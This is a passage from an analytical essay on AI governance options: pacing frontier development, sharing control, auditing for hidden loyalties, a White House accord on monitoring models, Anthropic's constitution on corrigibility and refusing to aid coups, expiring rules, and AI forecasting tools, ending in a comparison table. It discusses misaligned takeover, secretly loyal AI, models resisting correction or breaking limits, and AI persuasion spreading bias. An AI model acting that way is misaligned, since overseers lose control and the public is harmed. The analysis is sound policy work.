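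Critics doubt that the companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. His objection is a good reason to give the decision to someone else, but it doesn't show that the present speed is safe. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate their pacing, which they said was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

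### The case against delay

The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, have not accepted Amodei's plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei would combine pacing with restrictions on the chips China can buy, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Those restrictions would help protect the American lead, which makes slowing down easier, but they also give China a reason to distrust any agreement.

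In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is an argument against stopping unilaterally, and that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Someone with 40 years left, who could expect 1,400 years if superintelligence went well, would gain life expectancy even if developing it carried a 97% chance of immediate death. Under many assumptions, he favours building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could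 do more harm than good.

This argument is much stronger against long delays than short ones. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose superintelligence would save all of them if it went well, but had a 20% chance of killing everyone. Waiting a year would then be worthwhile for people alive today if it cut the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If Amodei is right about what an extra year or two could achieve, a delay of that length would easily be worthwhile. But if the death rate stayed the same, even eliminating the risk wouldn't justify waiting more than about 30 years for their sake. Anyone who also counts future generations could accept a much longer delay.

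How a pause ends also matters. If companies kept buying chips while training was paused, progress could jump as soon as training resumed. If an authority monitored every large computer to enforce the pause, it might keep that power afterwards. A pause would give people time to respond to gradual disempowerment, but companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already have.

### Sharing control of AI

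Different safeguards address the three routes to an AI-enabled coup. Armed forces could require their machines to obey the law rather than one commander. Outside auditors could search training data and models for hidden loyalties. A company or government project could give several independent bodies access to its strongest systems, so that no small group had unmatched abilities. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly recommends that no single company or country dominate the institutions that govern AGI.

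Adding more AI developers is a poor way to share control. If each developer has a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of ten independent developers will do so is about 40%. They would also compete, and a company that competes by replacing people may speed up gradual disempowerment. A single project that answers to several governments avoids some of these problems. Its members could require everyone's consent to give an AI system new powers, but let any one member suspend the system. However, a hostile member could then keep stopping the project.

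Having more suppliers can also make one company's refusal less effective. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. If three companies can each provide what a government wants, and each has an independent 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is about 34%. A law that binds every supplier would be a stronger check, if the government obeyed it.

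The White House accord of September 2026 relies on checks inside each company. Executives of six companies signed the one-page document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that there is no formal way to enforce these promises.

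The follow-up has produced dates but no published results yet. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend what the government should regulate. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models.

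The accord could help catch a misaligned model, since its controls cover hacking and unexpected access to other systems. It offers much less protection against a coup, because executives who wanted a secretly loyal AI would be paying the auditor and might influence the board. The government can already stop a model, even without clear rules for doing so. According to Nolan, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, while officials explained little about how they were making such decisions.

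Evaluators inside the companies are a more promising check. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October. Mowshowitz says the companies haven't given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also expects companies to find ways to game the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. And if evaluators need a company's permission, the company could withdraw their access when someone inside has something to hide.

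Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. By November, the plan had grown to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The alerts could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The plan doesn't limit what either government can do with AI at home, and neither side has agreed to slow down.

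### The character of AI systems

A completely obedient AI would help a dictator as readily as it would a doctor. An AI that acted on its own moral judgement might refuse the dictator, but if its training had gone wrong, it might also resist correction. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values and also to be corrigible, which means accepting correction from people.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 allows Claude to decline to take part in something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would. But Claude must not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to stop people from overseeing or retraining it. For now, Anthropic ranks this kind of safety above Claude's broader ethical judgement when the two conflict, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it.

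The constitution also covers coups. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the many hands that any seizure of power needs, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process for gaining it is fair, whether courts or voters can still hold those gaining it to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control is on a short list of things Claude must never do.

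A rule like this matters more for machines than for people because copies of one model tend to behave alike. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of refusing an unlawful order, at least one will almost certainly refuse. If 1,000 machines instead run one model with a 1% chance of refusing, there is a 99% chance that they all obey. One decision about training could therefore determine how an entire army responds.

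However, whoever controls the training can also remove the rule. A model that accepts correction makes this easier, because it wouldn't resist being retrained to serve a plotter. The constitution is therefore a better safeguard against customers and outside officials than against a small group within Anthropic, unless outsiders can check what the company trains. Writing down good values also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe.

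Giving AI stronger values of its own also carries risks. Compassion can make a system easier to threaten, and a small error in an ambitious system's values could do vast harm. If billions of copies share one company's idea of good character, any mistake in that idea could affect everyone. It seems safer to give AI strong reasons to refuse and very little ambition to reshape the world.

### Rules that expire

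Legislators will probably have to decide who owns asteroids, and whether digital minds have rights, before anyone understands the questions well. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that major treaties on these subjects lapse unless governments vote to renew them. It also suggests an explicitly temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. An expiry date prevents a rule from staying in force just because governments can't agree to change it.

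Expiry dates have had mixed results. In 2001, the US Congress set some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire in 2005. It later made most of them permanent and repeatedly renewed two others, which finally lapsed in 2020. Leaders can therefore keep a "temporary" power for a long time, but each renewal vote gives opponents a chance to end it.

Good rules can lapse as well. Suppose a ban on claiming other star systems needs renewal every ten years and has a 90% chance of passing each time. The chance that it passes the nine renewals needed to last a century is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If one renewal fails, the first settlers could make claims that nobody can reverse. A ban might be safer if it stayed in force until governments agreed on a replacement, with a compulsory review every ten years. But then any country that benefited from the ban could make it permanent by blocking every replacement.

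The Antarctic Treaty is an encouraging precedent. Since 1961 it has frozen countries' territorial claims without deciding which are valid. But nobody has had much to gain from breaking it, whereas space could offer enormous wealth. A ban there would work only if governments could detect and stop a secret launch.

A temporary law about digital minds can also have permanent effects. For example, a law might give them votes for 15 years. If they number a million at first and double each year, there will be over 8 billion after 13 years, and they could outvote humans when the law comes up for renewal. Even if humans could still win that vote, taking votes away from conscious beings might be wrong. But denying digital minds all protection until philosophers agree could be just as irreversible for those who suffer in the meantime.

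Legislators could start with protections that are easy to grant and adjust, such as bans on deliberately creating minds that suffer and limits on mass copying. They could leave voting rights and large-scale ownership until later. This would reduce some s-risks, but only if inspectors could see what companies run on their computers and could recognise suffering in it, which nobody yet knows how to do.

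### AI for deliberation and forecasting

AI could also help people make these decisions better. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends using it for moral reflection, possibly with systems that can produce ethical arguments no human has thought of. Other tools could summarise what thousands of citizens think, check politicians' claims or predict a policy's effects.

Researchers have tested some of these tools. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) studied a system that drafts a group statement from people's opinions and revises it after they criticise it. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and their groups were less divided afterwards. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that talking to a language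 model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

A less divided group isn't necessarily closer to the truth, and a system that can persuade people to drop false beliefs could probably also persuade them to adopt new ones that are false. If most of a country consulted the same AI adviser, one hidden bias could shift the beliefs of millions of people in the same direction, as in the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled. Using several independently built systems would help, unless their developers trained them on much the same material.

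AI forecasters are easier to check, at least over short periods. If a system gives a 70% chance to each of 1,000 events over the next year, about 700 of them should happen. No similar test exists for a forecast about the next million years. The most useful questions are therefore about signposts that people will soon observe, such as whether AI will do half of a company's research by next summer. A government could also ask how a waiting period would change the forecast. But a coup plotter could use the same forecasts, so it matters who gets access first.

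### The actions compared

The proposed actions affect one another. Enforcing a slowdown tends to concentrate power, while spreading AI among more developers makes a slowdown harder to enforce. Inspectors who answer to several governments could make both actions safer, and expiry dates could limit the inspectors' powers. Corrigible AI is safer when outsiders oversee the people who train it. Good deliberation takes time, which a slowdown could provide.

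In the table, E marks an entry that rests at least partly on experiments or past events, and A marks one that rests on argument alone. Only four of the 25 entries are marked E, and their evidence all comes from cases far smaller than the outcome at stake.

| Action | Misaligned takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Tyranny | S-risks | Early lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing AI development | Helps (A): more time to find and fix faults | Helps (A): people can respond while they still have leverage | Unclear (A): time to build checks, but enforcers gain power | Unclear (A): depends on who uses the time | Helps (A): delays irreversible choices |
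| Sharing control of AI | Unclear (A): audits help, extra developers hurt | Harms (A): competitors replace people faster | Helps (E): past coups failed when soldiers refused | Unclear (A): restrains cruel rulers, but more parties can make threats | Helps (A): nobody can fix the rules alone |
| Giving AI good character | Unclear (E): models with published values still broke limits | Unclear (A): honest advice, but more reliance on it | Helps (A): machines refuse to join a coup, unless someone retrains them | Unclear (A): refuses cruelty, but small errors in values could be terrible | Harms (A): one company's values could spread everywhere |
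| Temporary rules for digital minds and space | Unclear (A): rights could buy peace or give AI resources | Unclear (A): votes for AI may be impossible to withdraw | Unclear (A): a ruler can ignore expiry dates | Helps (A): protects digital minds early | Helps (E): some past powers did lapse |
| AI for deliberation and forecasting | Unclear (A): earlier warnings, if the AI is honest | Unclear (A): informs people, but they may defer to it | Unclear (A): exposes plots and helps plotters | Helps (A): more thought about who can suffer | Unclear (E): trials reduced division, which can also entrench errors |
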